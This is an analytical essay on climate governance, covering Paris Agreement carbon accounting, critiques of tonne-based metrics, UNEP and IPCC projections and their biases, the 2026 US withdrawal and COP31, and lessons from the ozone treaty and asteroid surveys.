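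Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets governments trade emission cuts. To prevent double counting, a rule borrowed from double-entry bookkeeping requires a country that sells a cut to add those tonnes back to its own total, so that only the buyer counts them. In the first trade under these rules, in early 2024, Switzerland acquired just under 2,000 tonnes of cuts from a programme that introduced electric buses in Bangkok, and Thailand could no longer count those tonnes towards its own target. But the rule doesn't show that the buses would have stayed diesel without Swiss money.

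The parties to the Paris Agreement also agreed to seek a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. That aim is the origin of the net zero targets that well over 100 countries now have. It has a sound physical basis, because warming depends mainly on the total CO2 that people have ever emitted and so continues until they stop adding to that total. But emissions and removals that balance in national accounts may not balance in the atmosphere. Governments commonly credit themselves with CO2 that existing forests would have absorbed anyway, while many climate-model estimates of how much people can safely emit already allow for that uptake. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Allen and colleagues argued that countries should stop using such forests to cancel fossil emissions, and that people would eventually have to put a tonne of carbon back underground for every tonne they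 take out.

### The case against carbon metrics

Moreno, Speich Chassé and Fuhr (2015) take the criticism further in *Carbon Metrics*, an essay for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation. They accept that climate change is real and urgent, but argue that measuring it in tonnes of carbon dioxide has determined which solutions people can imagine.

The essay compares carbon to calories. A dieter who eats only chocolate can stay within a calorie limit without eating well. Similarly, a company can earn carbon credits by replacing a varied landscape with fast-growing eucalyptus, even as the trees dry out the soil and drive away wildlife. Climate specialists have come to describe biodiversity as a "carbon co-benefit". Counting in tonnes also makes poor countries look like cheaper places to cut emissions than rich ones, but many of these cuts would use land where people already live. The essay warns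 that outsiders could take control of this land in the name of the climate.

Their best evidence comes from the history of gross domestic product (GDP). Simon Kuznets, who developed national income statistics for the United States in the 1930s, left out unpaid housework for reasons that applied to his own research, and doubted that very different economies could be sensibly compared. At a 1947 conference in Washington, the British economist Richard Stone asked what possible interest there was in comparing the United States with China or India. Another participant replied that international organisations already used the figures and would keep using them, so statisticians had better produce good ones. Stone then designed the system that the United Nations adopted. Politicians took up the single number, and the experts' warnings stayed in the appendices. This is much like Merton's displacement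 of goals, except that outsiders, rather than the office's own staff, forgot what the number was for.

But the comparison also supports counting. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that the same statistics exposed the gap between rich and poor countries, and that leaders of newly independent states used them to demand a fairer world economy. Poorer countries have similarly used carbon accounts to show that the United States alone has produced about a quarter of all CO2 from fossil fuels.

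Jan Konietzko, a sustainability adviser, gave part of this criticism a popular name, "carbon tunnel vision", in a widely shared diagram. It shows a figure looking down a tunnel at carbon emissions, with water shortages, species loss, poverty and other problems outside the field of view. People who make this argument object that the range of harms has been narrowed. They want governments to measure more things, which is possible within the existing system. For example, Rogelj (2026), an Imperial College climate scientist who worked on UNEP's latest scenarios, says the modellers ruled out pathways that would use too much bioenergy or threaten biodiversity and food supplies.

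Other critics object that the range of remedies has narrowed. In a preface to *Carbon Metrics*, Wolfgang Sachs argues that climate policy took a wrong turn in 1992 by limiting what comes out of chimneys and exhaust pipes instead of restricting exploration and mining. The essay cites research showing that the products of 90 companies and state enterprises account for two thirds of industrial-era emissions. Inventories assign those emissions to the countries where people burn the fuel. Norway can therefore report falling emissions while the oil and gas it exports release roughly ten times as much CO2 elsewhere. A group of countries led by Pacific islands now wants a treaty, named after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to stop the expansion of fossil fuels.

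People who mainly want to end fossil fuel use and people who worry about a narrow focus on carbon often campaign together, but they would judge the same policy differently. The first group could welcome a large dam that replaces a coal-fired power station, even if it floods a forest. The second would want to consider the forest, the river and the displaced villagers before deciding. *Carbon Metrics* makes both arguments without saying which should prevail when they conflict.

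### Why governments settled on tonnes

Defenders of the system reply that nearly 200 governments, deciding by consensus, could agree only on what they could check. Foreign experts review countries' emissions inventories under the convention's rules, but no one could audit a promise to avoid danger. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Their firmest obligation is to report what they emit, and other governments can use those reports to hold them to their targets.

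That explains why governments wanted numbers, but it doesn't explain as well why they chose these ones. Jan Minx and colleagues, who compiled a global emissions dataset in 2021, put the uncertainty at about 8 per cent for CO2 from fossil fuels, about 30 per cent for methane and about 70 per cent for CO2 from land use. Governments know how much fuel people burn because they tax it and companies keep sales records. They could count the output of mines and oil wells just as easily. If governments had cared only about checking, a treaty on coal, oil and gas would have been the obvious choice.

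Politics better explains the wide basket. Oil exporters would have blocked any limit on production, while a flexible target in tonnes offered something to almost everyone. Farming countries could plant trees, American companies could look for the cheapest cuts, and poorer countries could sell credits. The Paris Agreement does not mention coal, oil or fossil fuels. The parties first agreed to call for a transition away from fossil fuels in Dubai in 2023, more than thirty years after signing the convention.

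### Projected warming since Paris

The defenders also argue that the outlook has improved. Each year UNEP compares countries' policies and promises with the Paris goals. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives the latest ones.

| UNEP report | Warming this century under current policies | If countries carry out their pledges in full |
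|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

How much projected warming has fallen since 2015 depends on which starting estimate is used. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the world was heading for about 4°C when governments signed the Paris Agreement. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, an article in the Vietnamese environmental journal Tạp chí Môi trường, puts the figure at 3 to 3.5°C. The current projection is 2.8°C, so the fall is between 0.2 and 1.2 degrees.

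The treaty accounts for only part of this improvement. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but also notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts and that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than people expected ten years ago. Much of the fall in the price of solar panels came from German subsidies and Chinese factories, which governments supported for industrial as well as environmental reasons. A new method of calculation accounted for 0.1°C of the drop in projected warming between the 2024 and 2025 reports.

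The latest figures are also worse than last year's. Rogelj estimates warming of 2.1°C even if every country meets its pledges and its net zero target, and he attributes the worsening mainly to policy reversals in the United States. The convention's objective, a stable concentration of greenhouse gases, is further away than when diplomats wrote it. The air contained about 356 parts per million of CO2 in 1992 and more than 425 in 2025. On this evidence, the convention's members have probably helped make the worst outcomes less likely, but the danger they set out to prevent has grown.

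UNEP has also had to change the target it measures progress against. Its scientists concluded in 2026 that overshooting 1.5°C is now unavoidable, so they compared countries' pledges with a new scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Even if countries fulfilled all their pledges, including those that depend on outside help, annual emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the new scenario, compared with 25 billion above the old one. The nine-billion-tonne difference comes from the change of scenario, not from emissions cuts, and Rogelj warned readers not to mistake it for progress.

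The new scenario also relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air by the end of the century. UNEP estimates that emissions at today's rate add about 200 billion tonnes every five years, so future generations would have to remove about eight years' worth. UNEP describes the world's ability to do this as uncertain. A government can show today that its plans are consistent with 1.5°C only by counting on removals that mostly don't exist yet.

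None of this has made UNEP's language milder. PBS News' *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says* (2026) called the admission about 1.5°C a "strategic retreat". But the same September report warned that ice sheets, Atlantic currents and the Amazon rainforest could pass irreversible tipping points with catastrophic consequences, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026). Critics said the report lacked a remedy. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) complained that it hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels.

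### The American withdrawal and the Antalya conference

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the convention, along with the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. The country's second departure from the Paris Agreement took effect later that month. Leaving the convention is a larger step, because the United States had belonged to it since 1992 under presidents of both parties. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect one year after the United Nations receives formal notice.

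The United States had already begun to withdraw from emissions accounting. In 2025 the government missed the deadline for its annual inventory for the first time. It also asked UNEP to remove American data from that year's Emissions Gap Report, according to *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, an Inside Climate News article reposted by e-mc2.gr. Inger Andersen, UNEP's director, called this impossible because there is "one planet". Outside researchers can still estimate American emissions from fuel statistics and satellites, so the loss is less serious than the end of warhead inspections. But other governments will find it harder to hold the United States to a figure it has not reported.

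The convention's members failed to agree on a closing political declaration, the "Antalya pact", at their 31st annual conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the Europeans in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group close to many developing countries. They write that many poorer countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weak promises of money, until the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. The accounts differ over who was unreasonable, but the dispute over fossil fuels is central to both.

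In the rest of the conference, delegates agreed on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, including further work on a set of indicators for adaptation to climate change. The members evidently find it easier to agree to measure more harms than to limit the fuels that cause most of them. Governments that wanted to go further did so outside the formal talks. Growing coalitions backed "roadmaps" for moving away from fossil fuels, and about 80 countries set a goal of getting 35 per cent of the energy people use from electricity by 2035.

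Simon Stiell, the head of the convention's secretariat, spoke of deep disappointment and of scope to reform the process, though delegates had also failed to agree on reform. Under the convention's draft rules, unfinished items go automatically on to the agenda of the next session. In Antalya these included the programme for cutting emissions and how members should make decisions.

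## Climate science assessments and the worst outcomes

The governments that met in Antalya get their scientific advice from the IPCC. Two United Nations agencies founded it in 1988, the year the Toronto conference compared climate change to nuclear war. Critics say the IPCC has paid too little attention in its reports to the worst that could happen. Researchers have tested this claim by comparing old projections with later measurements and by counting how often the reports mention each level of warming.

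### How the IPCC writes its reports

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Its members elect a group of climate experts to lead each five-to-seven-year cycle of work, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021). Governments agree on an outline, and volunteer scientists then assess the published research. Working Group I covers physical science, Working Group II impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. The IPCC estimates that about 50,000 relevant papers are published each year.

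Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors and approve it by consensus. The authors can refuse changes that contradict the full report, but one government can delay approval of a sentence it dislikes.

IPCC assessments use fixed terms for probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. A "likely" range for sea-level rise can therefore leave out up to a third of the probability, including the worst outcomes.

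### The "least drama" thesis

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) claimed that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", though sceptics have often accused them of exaggerating. The paper drew on several earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened.

| Subject | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and sea level, first report (1990) | Central estimates | Both rose less than projected |
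| Sea level, third report (2001) | Less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature, third report | A range | Upper part of the range |
| Arctic summer sea ice, fourth report (2007) | Gradual decline | Faster decline than in any of the models |

The IPCC's projections had also left out the carbon that thawing permafrost might release. A later expert review broadly agreed with the IPCC on hurricanes.

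The sample is small, the periods were short, and two of the comparisons used much of the same data. Mark England and colleagues reported in 2025 that Arctic summer sea ice had shown no significant decline since 2005, so the ice now looks like weaker evidence of underestimation than it did in 2013.

The most detailed case concerns the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse would raise the sea by three to six metres over centuries or millennia. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, scientists saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than their models predicted. The IPCC could have published rough estimates from simpler methods, or presented its sea-level figures as a probable minimum. Instead, it assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its recent rate, and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, with a caveat about what it had omitted. Other scientists soon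 published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the IPCC scientists involved told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement possible at the time.

Brysse and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the values of science. Scientists admire restraint, and they find a false alarm more embarrassing than a missed danger. Statistical practice adds to the bias, since researchers usually demand 95 per cent confidence before they accept that an effect is real. Public attacks also contribute. In 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. A warm spell prevented it, newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman promised no more press releases until the agency had "a complete story to tell". But outside pressure can't be the whole explanation, because many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs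 even though no industry was attacking scientists over it.

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, was unconvinced and argued that these examples show a preference for what scientists can quantify. The two explanations make different predictions, because a preference for numbers would exclude reassuring processes as readily as alarming ones. The Antarctic case fits both, since the assessment left out a process that was both alarming and beyond what its authors could model. If RealClimate is right, this is close to Merton's goal displacement, because assessing model output takes the place of assessing the danger.

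Some newer evidence points the other way. Sebastian Galiani and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare the IPCC's technical summaries with its summaries for policymakers and with press coverage. According to an extract in The Spectator Australia, the emphasis moved towards the severe end of the evidence in the summaries for policymakers and again in the press, while staying within the IPCC's ranges. Brysse and colleagues could still be right, because they were mainly concerned with where scientists set the ranges. Scientists may set a range too low, and the people who summarise it may then stress its upper end.

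### Counting degrees

In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn, Schneider and colleagues searched the fifth report (2013–14) and the special reports published up to 2020 for mentions of temperatures in degrees Celsius. They compared the results with an estimate by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman of how likely each level of warming would be at 700 parts per million of CO2. Many scenarios that climate modellers used at the time passed that concentration by 2100.

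| Warming | Estimated probability | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | About two thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6°C or more | 10% | Less than 1% |

More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C.

A second study, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), covered reports from all six assessment cycles. The first four cycles gave roughly equal attention to temperatures above and below 2°C. The fifth shifted strongly towards 2°C, and in the sixth (2021–22) only 14 per cent of temperature mentions were above 2°C, while 49 per cent were of 1.5°C. Leaving out the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C reduced the 1.5°C share only to 45 per cent.

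The 2021 comparison depends on a concentration that now looks high. Hausfather (2026) calculates in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that today's policies would lead to 2.9°C of warming in 2100, with a 90 per cent range of 2.2 to 3.9°C. The chance of passing 2°C under those policies is therefore above 95 per cent, yet about six in seven of the temperature mentions in the sixth report are of 2°C or less. This mismatch between likelihood and coverage remains for warming of 2 to 4°C, but 6°C this century has become so unlikely that sparse coverage of it is easier to defend.

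Counting temperatures has other problems. Jehn and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that only 10 to 40 per cent of mentions of temperatures above 4°C referred to a change in the global average. Others were about local warming, and one was about the temperature salmon prefer. The raw counts therefore overstate coverage of a very hot world. But they also overstate attention to low temperatures. A sentence that repeats the Paris target counts as a mention of 1.5°C, while a study of how maize would fare under the highest emissions scenario doesn't count unless it includes a temperature. A useful test, suggested by a reader in an online discussion of the 2022 study, would be to check how many of the low figures appear next to phrases such as "Paris Agreement".

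### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

Luke Kemp, who had worked on both counts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also led a proposal for more research on the worst cases. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of essential systems such as food, within years or decades. They proposed four lines of research:

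- How the Earth might behave under extreme warming over the long term, and whether this could cause mass extinctions.
- How climate change could cause mass death and illness, for instance through famine, extreme weather, war or disease.
- How fragile societies are, and how one failure could set off others.
- How to combine these findings with other global dangers in a single assessment.

The third line matters because moderate warming could be catastrophic if several things went wrong together. The four largest maize-growing regions produce 87 per cent of the crop, according to one study that Kemp and colleagues cite. The annual chance of production losses above 10 per cent in these regions rises from 7 per cent at 2°C to 86 per cent at 4°C. If governments responded by banning food exports, importing countries could run short even if the world still had enough food. Research on such chains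 of events is scarce. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 9 per cent included a dedicated discussion of the more extreme effects or of wider breakdown.

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that catastrophes deserve study but denied that scientists neglect them. The highest emissions scenarios, which they considered implausible, made up about half of the scenario mentions in Working Group II's recent reports. They cited economic projections in which more plausible warming would cost 2 to 15 per cent of world output in 2100, while average incomes in most countries would still more than double. They also warned that frightening forecasts can do harm, as when fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child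 policy.

In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered that using a high-emissions scenario is not the same as studying catastrophe. They have the stronger argument here, since researchers can project crop yields at 4°C without examining whether any government would fall. The economic projections are likewise weak evidence against a collapse, because the models leave out most of the ways one might happen.

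One of their own arguments is also weak, because it assumes that a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe. They listed five places where things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each had a 99 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, they wrote, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05). But if all five had to fail, and the failures were independent, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The 1 per cent chance of each failure is invented in any case, so the calculation shows only how much the result depends on the way failures combine.

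Other critics feared that talk of catastrophe would make people give up. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues found no strong evidence for this, since studies comparing hopeful and fearful messages have had mixed results. The population example is harder to dismiss, but it mainly shows the danger of basing coercive policies on a bad forecast.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

Burgess and colleagues objected most to RCP8.5, a scenario named after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it reaches in 2100. Modellers published it in 2011, after a decade in which world CO2 emissions had risen by 30 per cent. It assumes no climate policy and a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. The fifth report's best estimate for this scenario was about 4.3°C of warming by late this century.

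The modellers chose RCP8.5 from around the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, but many other researchers called it "business as usual", as if it were the most likely future. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that the amount of coal use it assumed was exceptionally unlikely. Defenders replied that total emissions had so far stayed close to the scenario's, and that feedbacks such as thawing permafrost could produce similar warming from lower emissions.

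In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed seven scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They dropped the old highest emissions as "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions trends. Hausfather calculates that the highest new scenario leads to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.7°C for RCP8.5's direct successor. The lowest leads to 1.6°C, up from 1.5°C, and now passes 1.5°C by a wider margin in mid-century before temperatures fall.

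Part of the drop in the highest warming scenario reflects real progress. In *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), Hausfather, Peters and Forster gave a preliminary estimate of 2.8°C of warming under today's policies, compared with an average of about 3.5°C in the older no-policy scenarios. Expected warming has therefore fallen by about 0.7°C. RCP8.5 is about 1.7°C above the estimate for today's policies, and the other 1°C of that gap reflects how unlikely RCP8.5 was from the start.

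President Trump wrote on 16 May 2026 that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission and doesn't produce the scenarios, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck*. The episode illustrates the uneven pressure that Brysse and colleagues described. The most optimistic scenarios, in which emissions began to fall quickly after 2020, were also out of date, but Trump attacked only the pessimistic one.

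### Narrowing or learning

Modellers seem to have lowered the top of the range mostly because they learned from events. Coal use levelled off and solar power became cheap, so they revised their view of what was plausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgement and accept that the future could fall outside their range. Their scenarios also assume that climate change will not disrupt economies, an assumption that matters most in the hottest scenarios. These are reasons to treat the new upper limit cautiously, but they don't justify bringing back the old one.

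Learning explains the growing attention to 1.5°C much less well. If the IPCC had been following the evidence on likelihood, it would have mentioned 1.5°C less often as the chance of staying below it shrank. Jehn and colleagues think the IPCC mentioned it more often mainly because of the Paris Agreement, and some of their critics agree. Governments asked for the 2018 special report when they adopted the agreement. But the shift began in the fifth report, completed in 2014, before the Paris conference, so the 2°C limit that governments adopted in 2010 probably had an influence too.

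A report that concentrates on lower temperatures can still describe severe harm. Since 2001 the IPCC has rated five broad "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather and large-scale irreversible change. In the sixth report, all five reach "very high" risk somewhere between 1.2 and 4.5°C, compared with only two in the fifth. By this measure, the sixth report found more severe harm at lower temperatures. The 2018 special report also alarmed the public about warming that many people had considered fairly safe.

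The narrowing in severity is clearer in the outcomes the reports cover than in the temperatures. They cover crops, coasts and heatwaves in much more depth than famine on several continents or the collapse of states. One reason is that they can assess only what other researchers have published, and Kemp and colleagues found very few papers on catastrophic scenarios. Governments could change that by commissioning a special report on catastrophic climate change, which Kemp and colleagues asked for partly because the special report on 1.5°C had prompted so much new research.

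### Tipping points in the sixth and seventh reports

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The IPCC has become more willing to discuss such changes since 2007. *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis*, a volume of its sixth report, stated that unlikely outcomes, including ice-sheet collapse and abrupt changes in ocean currents, "cannot be ruled out" and belong in any assessment of risk. The IPCC projected a likely sea-level rise of up to about one metre by 2100 under the highest emissions, but added that a rise approaching two metres was possible because scientists understand the ice sheets poorly. Earlier reports had left this kind of warning out of their main figures. The IPCC had medium confidence that the main Atlantic current system would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

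The volume listed 15 parts of the climate system that might pass a tipping point. According to the IPCC, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would almost completely disappear over several millennia if warming stayed between 2 and 3°C.

Researchers outside the IPCC have gone further. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by Kemp's co-author Timothy Lenton of the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point. Some coral specialists expect more of the reefs to adapt.

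Governments had a proposal for a special report on tipping points in the seventh cycle, but they commissioned only one special report, on cities, due in March 2027. They did agree in February 2025 that the physical science volume would include a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and other unlikely but severe events. The final synthesis is due by late 2029. Work on the reports has continued despite the American withdrawal.

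The new modelling should also give the authors more to assess. In earlier rounds, modellers set the amount of CO2 in the air in advance. Most of the new runs will start from emissions and let each model calculate how much CO2 the land and oceans absorb. If warming weakens that absorption or thaws permafrost, the projected temperatures can reflect this, although not every model represents every feedback.

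The runs will also continue beyond 2100, to at least 2150 in every scenario and to 2500 in some. The old cut-off at 2100 left out much of the danger. Hausfather calculates that today's policies have less than a 5 per cent chance of causing more than 4°C of warming by 2100, but a 25 per cent chance by 2150.

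## Ozone and asteroids: narrow tasks that reduced the danger

Climate negotiators modeled the structure of their 1992 convention on earlier ozone agreements, in which a general treaty was followed by protocols with binding limits. The ozone negotiators had an even narrower task, ending the production of particular chemicals, and they largely achieved it. Astronomers who look for asteroids on course for Earth also have a narrow task, which is mostly finding and counting rocks. In both cases the danger fell while people worked for decades on a small, measurable job, which is hard to reconcile with the view that narrowing a standing body's task defeats its purpose.

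### The Montreal Protocol

Ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet-B radiation in the stratosphere. This radiation causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and break apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. Under the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third.

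In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments limited five CFCs and three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. They tightened the CFC limits twice in the next five years.

| Year agreed | Limits on the original five CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
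| 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten more years, and from 1990 the Multilateral Fund helped them pay for the change. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, governments worldwide had ended CFC production for uses that release the gas by 2010. Developed countries phased out the main replacements, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), by 2020, and developing countries are due to do so by 2030.

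The treaty measures chemicals in tonnes weighted by ozone depletion potential, which is the amount of ozone that one kilogram of a chemical destroys divided by the amount that one kilogram of CFC-11 destroys. Halon-1301 scores 10 and HCFC-22 scores 0.055, so 100 tonnes of each count as 1,000 and 5.5 weighted tonnes. Climate negotiators later adopted a similar measure, CO2-equivalent, for greenhouse gases, but the ozone weights caused less trouble. CFCs and halons had separate ceilings, so no country could make extra CFCs by cutting halons. Once the target for each group was zero, the chemicals' relative weights hardly mattered.

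Governments could tighten the limits quickly because of a procedure called adjustment. If they cannot agree by consensus on a stricter limit for a chemical already on the list, they can adopt it with two thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developed and the developing countries present. The new limit binds every party after six months, without further ratification. Governments have never needed to vote, but any that considered blocking a limit knew it could be outvoted. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

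Panels of experts, many of them engineers at companies that used the chemicals, advised on how fast to phase them out. They went through solvents, foams, refrigerators and fire extinguishers one by one, asking what could replace the chemical in each use and by when. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson credits these panels with much of the treaty's success. Companies sent their engineers partly to learn how others were solving the same problems, and the panels repeatedly found that users could give up the chemicals sooner than expected. John Evans would call this a thin debate, since the panels did not have to ask whether people needed so many air conditioners.

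### The recovery of the ozone layer

By 2021 world consumption of ozone-depleting substances had fallen to 1.35 per cent of its 1986 level, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*. The ozone layer responds much more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades or centuries. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

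The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery, because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency. An unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, had prolonged the ozone loss. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals in the air had still been at their 2000 level.

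Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, separated the treaty's effect from the weather's. They looked for the pattern of ozone change, by month and altitude, that models predict when ozone-depleting chemicals decline, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that this decline was the main cause of the recovery.

In 2009, Newman and colleagues modelled what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In their model, two thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065, and people in Washington would have got sunburnt after about five minutes in the summer sun.

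### Gaps in the chemical lists

Scientists can check governments' reports by measuring ozone-depleting chemicals in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced about 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, as the Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers.

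Legal exemptions have proved harder to deal with. The treaty does not limit chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of this material would escape and that its production would decline (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Instead, feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent escapes, according to Down To Earth's report on the study, *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 per cent escaped (2.63 × 7.2 ≈ 19). At current rates, they could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by six to eleven years. Governments discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

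The limits apply to making and buying chemicals, so they also miss the CFCs already inside old refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Leaks from these could delay the closing of the ozone hole by up to six years, according to *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*. Nitrous oxide, much of which comes from fertiliser, isn't on the lists, although A. R. Ravishankara and colleagues calculated in 2009 that it had become the most damaging ozone-depleting gas people emit. These gaps have slowed the recovery without reversing it.

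### The Kigali Amendment

The treaty created a new problem because manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs contain no chlorine, so their ozone depletion potential is zero, and anyone looking only at that measure would have seen no reason to avoid them. One common mixture, R-410A, traps about 15 per cent more heat per tonne over a century than the HCFC-22 it replaced in many air conditioners.

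In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, governments meeting in Rwanda adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase HFCs down. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), these were the first chemicals on the treaty's lists that do not deplete ozone. Countries count them in CO2-equivalent and must cut them by 80 to 85 per cent, on schedules that end between 2036 and 2047. So far, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and the secretariat projects that the cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

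The parties had a better reason to take on HFCs than keeping their institution alive, since their own rules had helped create the market for these chemicals. They widened the range of harms they addressed but kept the same remedy, a schedule of cuts for a listed group of chemicals. A sceptic might still compare them with the March of Dimes, which found a new cause once it had a polio vaccine, and the secretariat now promotes "sustainable cooling" in general, including shaded buildings and efficient fans. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund over three years, but also decided to try a shorter working meeting and asked some technical committees to report less often, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

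The original phase-out had already helped the climate a great deal, because CFCs are also greenhouse gases. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, cites an estimate that the phase-out will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the ozone treaty would cut greenhouse emissions by five to six times as much as the Kyoto Protocol's first target.

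### The asteroid survey

Planetary defence, the work of finding asteroids and comets that might hit Earth and preparing to deflect them, began with a focus on catastrophe. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated in *Nature* in 1994 that an asteroid a kilometre or two across could kill a quarter of the world's population, mostly by filling the air with dust and ruining harvests. That July, pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as Earth.

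Some weapons scientists wanted to prepare nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro objected that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. NASA concentrated on searching for near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. In 1998 it gave itself ten years to find 90 per cent of those at least one kilometre across. It announced in September 2011 that it had met the goal, having found 911 of an estimated 981.

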